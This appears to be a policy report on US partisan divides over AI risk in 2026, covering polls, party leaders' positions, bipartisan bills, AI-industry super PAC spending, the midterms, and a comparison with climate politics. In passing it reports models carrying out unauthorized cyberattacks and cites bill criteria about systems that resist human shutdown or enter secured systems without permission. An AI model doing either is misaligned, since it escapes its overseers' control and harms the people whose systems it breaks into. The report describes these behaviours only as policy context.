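YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a much wider gap. In its poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called AI risks "very serious." People could take "AI risks" to include lost jobs and electricity bills as well as extinction, so these figures may measure general worry. They may also measure how intense that worry is, since they leave out everyone who thinks the risks are real but would not call them very serious.

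National figures suggest that most people's main worry about AI is not that it will act on its own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* also found that voters were more worried about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control.

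### How fast AI should develop

Polls differ on the size of the party gap over the pace of AI. YouGov (2026) found almost no gap at the start of June, when 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In a survey by The Associated Press and the research organization NORC, which the Los Angeles Times reported four months later (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), about three quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did.

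Perhaps Republicans changed their minds over the summer. By September the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown and Trump was arguing against one, so Republicans had a clearer party cue than in June. But the two organizations recruit people differently and worded their questions differently, and either difference could account for some of the change.

The AP-NORC poll found more agreement on keeping AI under human control. About 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure this. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the same about economic growth and about competing with countries like China.

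In the Politico poll, 58 percent of voters on the left and 44 percent of those on the right wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, while 40 percent of those on the right wanted it to continue. Competition with China also matters, because slowing down might mean giving up an American lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Americans were divided over whether to slow down if it meant falling behind, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

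The gap between Democrats and Republicans on international AI regulation depends heavily on how pollsters ask about other countries. In February, the Program for Public Consultation (2026), a group at the University of Maryland, asked people whether the United States should work with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. Support was 82 percent among Democrats and 78 percent among Republicans. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose acting independently. A Republican could consistently give both answers, but a senator deciding whether to support an actual treaty would hear arguments for both cooperation and independence.

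In at least one poll, most Republicans preferred careful AI development to a race with China. A Fox News survey reported in December 2025 found that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Republicans were more willing than Democrats to speed up, but majorities of both parties chose caution.

### Jobs

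Democrats have become more pessimistic than Republicans about AI's effect on jobs. In 2024, 58 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, 75 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans said so. Nearly all of the shift came from Democrats.

The gap is wider when people think about their own jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found that 50 percent of employed Democrats and 32 percent of employed Republicans worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. A Harris Poll survey reported by Axios (2026) found that 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages.

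Axios suggests that age may explain part of the gap between the parties, because younger voters lean left and many of them fear for entry-level jobs. In the Harris survey, 42 percent of the youngest adults and 37 percent of baby boomers expected harm to jobs and wages for people like them. Because both parties include people of all ages, that 5-point difference between generations can't explain most of an 8-point gap between parties, let alone the 18-point gap that Annenberg found.

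### Regulation

Majorities in both parties want the government to regulate AI, and most polls on the subject find small gaps between them. Besides the treaty, the Program for Public Consultation asked about a new federal agency to oversee AI, which 85 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans supported. It also asked about requiring AI programs to pass a government test before they can make important decisions, such as whom to hire or whose insurance claim to pay. 82 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans supported this. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support labeling deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio made with AI.

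These figures probably overstate how much the parties agree. The researchers picked the proposals because majorities of both parties had liked them in earlier surveys. They also briefed people on each proposal, which may produce more thoughtful answers but makes those people less typical of voters. And one of the proposals, a test for hiring software, has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

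In the Fox News poll in May, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that two thirds of Americans in the Annenberg survey thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, in roughly equal numbers across the parties. In the poll in the Cobb County Courier, 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said the government should regulate AI strictly.

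The gap was wider in Georgia shortly before the midterm elections. In a telephone survey of 1,000 likely voters in the state, conducted between 7 and 15 October and published by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), 82 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. Majorities of both parties agreed, which the newspaper presented as common ground, but the gap was 21 points, compared with 12 in the national poll on strict regulation. Georgia may be unusual, or the question's choice between government and business may have reminded voters of an older argument between the parties.

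People's answers also depend on who runs the government. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54 percent of Republicans but 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats trusted the European Union more than their own country. In a later CBS News poll, most Democrats doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, while Republicans were divided. So Democrats are somewhat more likely to want regulation but much less likely to trust the current government to carry it out.

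The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a poll in which just under two thirds of adults favored an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. In Politico's poll a year later, 48 percent wanted a pause.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies. The institute opposes pre-emption, a federal rule that would override state laws on AI, and says its earlier polls found overwhelming opposition to it in both parties. In the new survey, 62 percent of voters nationwide thought states should be free to regulate how businesses and households use AI. The researchers say they tried to word every question neutrally, but a campaigning group still decides which questions to ask and which results to emphasize. These polls are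 therefore weaker evidence of agreement between the parties than polls from organizations with no stake in the answer.

### Companies, data centers and the president

Republicans have become friendlier than Democrats toward most AI companies. Axios reports that the reputation score of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Gaps between the parties also widened for Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and for Meta and X.

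Anthropic is the exception. Earlier in 2026 it angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even so, the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' views of it was 1 point, and it ranked 15th among 100 well-known companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Either most Republicans hadn't heard about the dispute or they didn't hold it against the company.

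Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, divide voters more than any general question about AI. In the Georgia poll, 79 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans opposed building more of them. Opponents most often mentioned the environment, the lives of people nearby, and water and electricity use. The parties have disagreed about the environment for decades, so it isn't surprising that Democrats are more receptive to these complaints. According to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), Americans became more concerned about AI's environmental effects during the previous year.

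The gap between the parties is far larger when the question mentions Trump. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted in mid-September with no named sponsor. In it, 86 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI policy.

But many Republicans had not made up their minds about Trump's handling of AI. Only 40 percent approved of it and 42 percent were not sure, although 77 percent approved of his performance as president. In the same poll, 73 percent of Republicans said they put safety ahead of innovation in AI, only 7 points fewer than Democrats, but just 28 percent thought Trump put safety first. Most Republican voters either had not heard the president's position or had not yet adopted it.

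### The gaps side by side

The table lists the polls that give figures for both parties, from the narrowest gap to the widest.

| Question | Source, date and sample | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a treaty on large-scale AI | Program for Public Consultation, February 2026, 2,509 adults | 82% | 78% | +4 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026, adults | 71% | 66% | +5 |
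| Supports a federal AI agency | Program for Public Consultation, February 2026, 2,509 adults | 85% | 79% | +6 |
| Regulation should put the public before innovation | Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | 83% | 77% | +6 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center, June 2026, adults | 56% | 49% | +7 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | Pew Research Center, 2026, adults | 75% | 68% | +7 |
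| AI will threaten humanity's future | Cobb County Courier, reported December 2025 | 60% | 53% | +7 |
| Puts safety before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| AI will harm own career and wages | Axios, 2026 | 40% | 32% | +8 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | The Blaze, September 2026, 2,064 adults, by 2024 vote | 72% | 61% | +11 |
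| Government should regulate AI strictly | Cobb County Courier, reported December 2025 | 66% | 54% | +12 |
| Pause AI development | The Blaze, September 2026, 2,064 adults, by 2024 vote | 58% | 44% | +14 |
| Worried about losing job or hours to AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026, employed people among 1,330 citizens | 50% | 32% | +18 |
| Coordinate with other countries on AI | Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | About 60% | About 40% | About +20 |
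| Government should do more to regulate AI | Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026, 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | 82% | 61% | +21 |
| AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times, published October 2026, adults | About 75% | About 50% | Over +20 |
| AI risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| Opposes more data centers | Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026, 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | 79% | 47% | +32 |
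| Disapproves of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI*, September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 86% | 18% | +68 |

Democrats were more worried than Republicans, or keener on regulation, in every row. Most of the gaps under 10 points come from questions about whether something is a problem or whether a safeguard would be good. The gaps tend to be wider when a question mentions something the parties already argue about, such as Trump, foreign cooperation or the role of government in business.

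Timing may also explain why some polls found wider gaps than others. Several of the widest gaps come from September and October 2026, after months of news about AI and in the middle of an election campaign, while many of the narrow ones come from earlier in the year. But the September poll on safety and innovation found a gap of only 7 points, and Annenberg had already found an 18-point gap on job worries by March.

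The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked for people's overall view of AI, and 45 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans viewed it negatively, a gap of only 7 points. The gap on job worries was much wider, and the difference can't be due to timing because both results come from the same survey. Among all respondents, 42 percent viewed AI negatively. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reports a similar national figure, 46 percent, from an NBC News survey of registered voters at about the same time.

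### Which party voters trust on AI

So far, neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. In April, 51 percent of voters told Fox News that Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent said Republicans would, a difference within the poll's margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times and Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small lead. Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University Poll analyst listed AI among the issues on which independents sided with Democrats (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026).

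About 4 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. Even among people who identified with a party, only about half said their own party was better equipped to deal with it.

Few people vote based on worry about AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, June 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but ranked at least two other issues higher.

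## Where do politicians of each party stand on AI risk?

In December 2026, neither party had a unified position on AI risk. Donald Trump had called the danger a hoax, while two Republicans in the House had sponsored bills that would let the government halt dangerous AI systems. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities. Many other Democrats wanted safety tests and audits, and some put more emphasis on helping the industry innovate.

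### Trump and his Republican critics

Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight. States were passing their own AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order against them. It threatened to withhold some federal broadband funds from states whose AI laws his administration considered "onerous," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but in March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override the state laws, as Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* notes.

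In a social media post on 14 September 2026, Trump called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX." A week earlier, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence. Trump also wrote that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, and that AI and data centers would do more for the economy than oil or the internet. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was milder. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would do nothing about AI before the November election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

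On 29 September, two weeks after the post, Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, says the accord allows for the possibility of regulation but consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Since he signed an accord that includes safety audits despite his talk of a hoax, he may object more to binding rules than to the idea that AI needs checking.

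Josh Hawley of Missouri has broken with this line more often than any other Republican senator. He has joined Democrats on bills to have the government evaluate AI systems and to let people sue the companies that make them. Outside Congress, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon is also a skeptic, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has been among the loudest Republicans calling for states to regulate AI, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). Blair Levin, who worked on telecommunications policy in Democratic administrations, speculated to Broadband Breakfast that after a heavy Republican defeat, Hawley or DeSantis might run for president in 2028 against Vice President JD Vance on an anti-AI platform.

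Some Republicans changed their position on data centers. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development." In August 2026 he froze new grid connections for data centers, after requests for power exceeded five times the grid's record peak. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, also changed his position. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits after Abbott's announcement (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

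Trump continued to support data centers, saying that communities that rejected them would end up "backwards and poor," according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. His disagreement with Abbott was mainly about electricity and land. A governor can stop new data centers because voters fear higher bills, without believing that AI might escape human control.

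### Democrats between a ban and innovation

Earlier in 2026 Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers. After voters in many places approved local restrictions in November, he called for a national ban, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes such a ban.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and it would permanently prohibit superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that the government could break up companies that violated the law and imprison their executives for decades. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027.

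The ban's scope would depend on how the bill defines superintelligence. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists some of the bill's criteria: a system's ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. AI companies already use their models to write internal code, and some models have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, so the ban might cover systems close to today's, depending on how many of the criteria a system has to meet.

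A few Democrats take positions about as strong as Sanders's. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. William Lawrence, a new House member also from Michigan, campaigned against local data centers and called for a pause in AI development.

Other Democrats have worked more closely with the industry. In December 2025, House Democrats announced a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy to develop expertise "in partnership" with AI companies and others (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Representative Ritchie Torres of New York introduced a bill in 2025 aimed at "unleashing AI innovation," which critics thought too friendly to companies. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, tries to satisfy both groups of Democrats.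 His spokeswoman said in November 2026 that Senate Democrats wanted comprehensive legislation that would address AI's serious risks and keep America "at the forefront of innovation."

These positions have moved closer together since 2025. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, a co-chair of the innovation commission, has proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write security standards for organizations that use AI agents. The senators likely to run the relevant committees also want testing rather than bans. Maria Cantwell of Washington wants NIST to set enforceable safety standards, and Mark Warner of Virginia wants it to lead the testing of AI models. The National Law Review finds that Democrats agree on the need for guardrails but differ over licensing, liability and taxes. One proposal would require AI firms to obtain a federal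 charter, as banks do.

### Votes and bills with support from both parties

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that Republicans had put in their budget bill. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 52 of them voted against a policy that the White House favored and that Trump pursued by executive order five months later.

As with the Byrd–Hagel resolution on climate, senators with different aims could vote the same way. Some wanted strict AI laws, others may have objected only to the federal government overruling the states, and none had to support a particular rule for AI companies. But the episode made pre-emption harder to propose. Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group in Washington, told Broadband Breakfast that opponents now call even narrow versions "a gift to big tech" before anyone has discussed what they would do.

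Several bills that would impose rules have sponsors from both parties. The table describes five of them, based on accounts by Crowell & Moring, Broadband Breakfast and Solender.

| Bill | What it would do | Sponsors | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) | Introduced in the Senate; sponsors pressed for a vote in September |
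| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Make developers of frontier models report incidents, keep assessing safety and, if they are large, accept independent audits; let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) | Introduced in the House in June; 11 cosponsors from both parties; Trahan is rewriting it |
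| AI Kill Switch Act | Make companies keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems; let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) | Still a proposal; Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress |
| AI LEAD Act | Classify AI systems as products, so that people they harm can sue under product liability law | Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat, Illinois) and Josh Hawley | Introduced in the Senate |
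| AI Agent Accountability Act | Let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers | Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut) | Still a proposal |

None of these bills had become law by early December. The sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would each let a member of the president's cabinet stop a company from running its own product. But cabinet members answer to the president, so they might never use this power if Trump continues to regard the danger from AI as a hoax.

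Republicans also disagree about whether the government should have this power. In September, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed a kill switch that companies would control. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, because he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, report that he wasn't sure whether anyone would object even to this narrower proposal.

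The bigger obstacle is pre-emption. Obernolte and Trahan first presented the FRONTIER Act as a single national standard that would replace differing state rules. After the election, Trahan began rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. She also wants companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If she does, the most detailed cross-party bill could become a Democratic one.

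Levin expects a standoff, with Democrats refusing to pass a bill that broadly overrides state laws and Trump refusing to sign one that leaves them in place. Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser to a Republican chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks the parties might compromise by overriding state laws only on safety testing. That would be a concession from Democrats who care about AI risk, because the safety testing rules are the part of the state laws that most directly address that risk.

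Congress has moved faster on AI issues that involve older concerns. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting and protect households from some of the electricity costs of data centers. One of its sponsors is Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from West Virginia. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, have both backed adding limits on AI chip exports to the annual defense bill. Support for either measure is weak evidence of concern about AI risk, since a legislator can vote for cheaper electricity or against selling chips to China without worrying about losing control of AI.

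In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by two Democrats and Moran. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. The same month, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, said he hoped to see "Republicans and Democrats finding common ground on addressing catastrophic risk," according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Cruz named no bill, so the remark commits him to very little, but he treated catastrophic risk from AI as a real problem two months after the president called it a hoax.

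### Who paid for the campaigns

Two networks of super PACs led the AI industry's spending on the 2026 elections. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of the networks, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national framework. By 29 October 2026 it had received about $125.8 million, according to Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings in Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. Almost all of that came from a few donors. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, their firm gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

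The pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry, which supported its allies and opposed its critics in both parties in the 2024 elections. It works through one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the super PAC gave each arm $10 million in the second quarter of 2026.

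The network's arms can therefore address each party's voters in familiar terms. According to Gold, American Mission's advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, called him a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly. Common Dreams reported that by June, the three candidates who had benefited most from the network's money were all Democrats, including Torres. The Nation (2026) found that in Democratic primaries, AI groups often supported the same centrists as cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups did, against candidates further to the left.

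The rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. It was founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, and it too has an arm for each party. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic has said that its donations can't go toward elections, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money. AI money therefore funded both sides of the argument over regulation, and each side looked for allies in both parties.

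Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analyzed FEC records for The Intercept and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. More than two fifths, $21.3 million, was spent for or against one Democratic House candidate, Alex Bores of New York, who had written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent the rest supporting him. Bores lost by about four points to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator endorsed by the governor and the retiring congressman. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg had also spent $10 million supporting Lasher, so it is unclear whether the AI money changed the result.

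Spending fell sharply after the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarizes the same analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million in cash, while Public First had spent $1.1 million. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future gives a different explanation, that money does more in primaries because voters know less about the candidates, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

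Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That comparison makes Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because many of its candidates held safe seats. It lost some expensive races, including a Senate race in South Carolina, where American Mission and a related group spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws.

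Leading the Future's biggest donors favor Republicans more than the network itself does. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, both mostly to Republicans. Those totals may include their donations to Leading the Future, some of which paid for advertisements supporting Democrats, so the share that went to Republicans is uncertain. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent about $224 million to support Republicans in Texas alone.

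### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They took at least 259 of the 435 House seats, a gain of 45, and Republicans took at least 173. In late November, one race in Minnesota was still undecided and two in Louisiana were going to December runoffs, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). In the Senate, Democrats won 56 seats and Republicans 44.

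With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill. To override a veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House, if everyone voted. Trump therefore still has strong influence over any AI law until January 2029.

In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters said AI and data centers were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. The question combined AI with data centers, so it can't show how many people were thinking about AI risk. Nazzaro and Frazin report that 76 percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community. Voters approved 40 of 41 state and local measures to limit data centers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. The Cato Institute points out that 21 of the successful measures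 were in Ohio and some only changed zoning or required officials to approve new projects.

AI probably decided fewer votes than the exit poll suggests. Respondents could call more than one issue major. The Cato Institute notes that AI ranked last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. In an October poll by The New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1 percent of voters named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

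Voters who said AI mattered a great deal were more likely to choose Democrats in the Senate races in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, but Democrats were already more opposed to data centers. In the August survey of 1,000 adults reported in the Talking Points Memo article, opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic even after adjustment for party, ideology and demographics. But some of them might have turned against data centers because a Democrat they already liked was campaigning against the centers.

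Several prominent Republicans who lost had ties to the issue. Abbott and Paxton lost in Texas after changing their positions, and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio lost to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had attacked tax breaks for data centers. But voters angry about prices, corruption and the war with Iran were turning against Republicans across the country, so the party might have lost these races anyway.

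Environmental groups quickly took up AI data centers as a political issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Climate Power, which campaigns for climate policy and so has a stake in the result, publicized a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue with battleground voters.

### What Democrats plan to do with their majorities

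House Democrats' agenda for their first 100 days is mostly about the cost of living. They plan early votes to reverse cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and to restore tax credits for private health insurance. On AI, The National Law Review expects them to begin with hearings and demands for documents, which need neither Republican votes nor Trump's signature. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

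Democrats' legislation is less settled. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before companies release new models and mandatory reporting of incidents. Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person. Democrats generally want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, the opposite of what the White House asked for in March.

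Democrats who may run for president in 2028 are talking about AI more. Mills and Curi report an analysis of 21 possible candidates, including Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Their mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled between the start of 2026 and mid-October. A group that campaigns for technology regulation commissioned the analysis. The count included remarks about data centers and phone bans in schools, so talk about AI risk probably increased less. Levin warns that if Democrats pass an AI law and AI stocks then crash, voters may blame the law whether or not it caused the crash.

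Democrats haven't agreed on who in Congress should write the law. Lieu has privately urged House leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI, which would bring together work now spread across many committees. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed one for the Senate in November and withheld his endorsement in the contest for Democratic leader while he pressed both candidates on the idea. He told them the party had "a two-year audition" before the presidential election to show it could deliver on AI safety, among other things.

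Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, supported a joint House-Senate committee. Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details. Sanders, who expects to chair the committee on health and labor, did not endorse it. Cruz said that taking AI away from the Commerce Committee "makes no sense." In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select committee to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, had declined in October to rule one out.

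Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December. He had not said whether he wanted a new committee.

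## Which conditions would divide the parties over AI risk, and which are already present?

Six conditions came before or alongside the party split on climate. By December 2026, AI risk fully met one of them and partly met four. It did not meet the sixth, a vote on a costly limit, which seems to have started the climate split.

| Condition | Climate precedent | Sign to look for on AI | Verdict, December 2026 |
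|---|---|---|---|
| One party's leaders become the main messengers | Democrats such as Al Gore dominated coverage from 2006 | Most political warnings about AI come from one party | Partly |
| A costly, concrete proposal reaches a vote | The energy tax of 1993 | A recorded vote in Congress on restricting frontier models | Not at all |
| The affected industry sides with one party | Most coal, oil and manufacturing groups fought binding limits alongside Republicans | Most AI companies and their money back one party | Partly |
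| Friendly media and think tanks supply a counter-argument | Conservative think tanks disputed the science before Kyoto | Outlets that one party's voters trust call the danger false or exaggerated | Partly |
| People connect the issue with older party disputes | Congress had already divided over the environment and regulation | Politicians argue about AI risk in terms of race, climate, labor or China | Partly |
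| Salience rises | Television stories about warming rose from 12 to 224 in one quarter of 1997 | More people follow AI and say it affects their vote | Fully |

Climate change is a single case, so it can't show which conditions are necessary or how many are enough. Several of them also appeared together during the dispute over Kyoto. The verdicts are only judgments of how closely AI risk now resembles climate change when the parties were dividing over it.

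### Messengers, votes and industry

The best-known people warning about AI are researchers and company heads, and politicians from both parties have joined them. The opposing side is more partisan because its most vocal member is the president. Republican voters therefore hear their own leaders disagree, which in Zaller's model should slow partisan sorting.

Many Republicans wanted stricter oversight of AI over the summer than Trump had ordered. His executive order of 2 June asked developers to take voluntary steps. A few weeks later, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats told the AI Policy Institute that they wanted the government to formally review the most advanced models before wide release. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so it has a stake in the result.

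Which party holds the presidency may do more to divide the parties over AI than anything a president says. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a daily survey of Americans, found that Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats in December 2024, the month after Trump's election. The researcher suggests that people may welcome a powerful new technology more readily when their party is in power. If so, part of today's gap could close under a Democratic president, whereas the climate gap has persisted through every change of president since 2001.

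Democrats will probably become more prominent messengers on AI risk in January 2027, when they take over the committees in both chambers of Congress and start choosing most of the witnesses. Republican chairmen invited more think-tank fellows to climate hearings after 1994, and Democratic chairmen may likewise invite more people who fear advanced AI.

They will also be able to bring bills to a vote. Congress has not yet voted on restricting frontier models, and the 99 to 1 Senate vote on state AI laws did not require any senator to impose a cost on anyone. A House vote on Sanders's ban would be the closest equivalent to the energy tax vote, because the ban is an expensive proposal from one party that some of its own members dislike.

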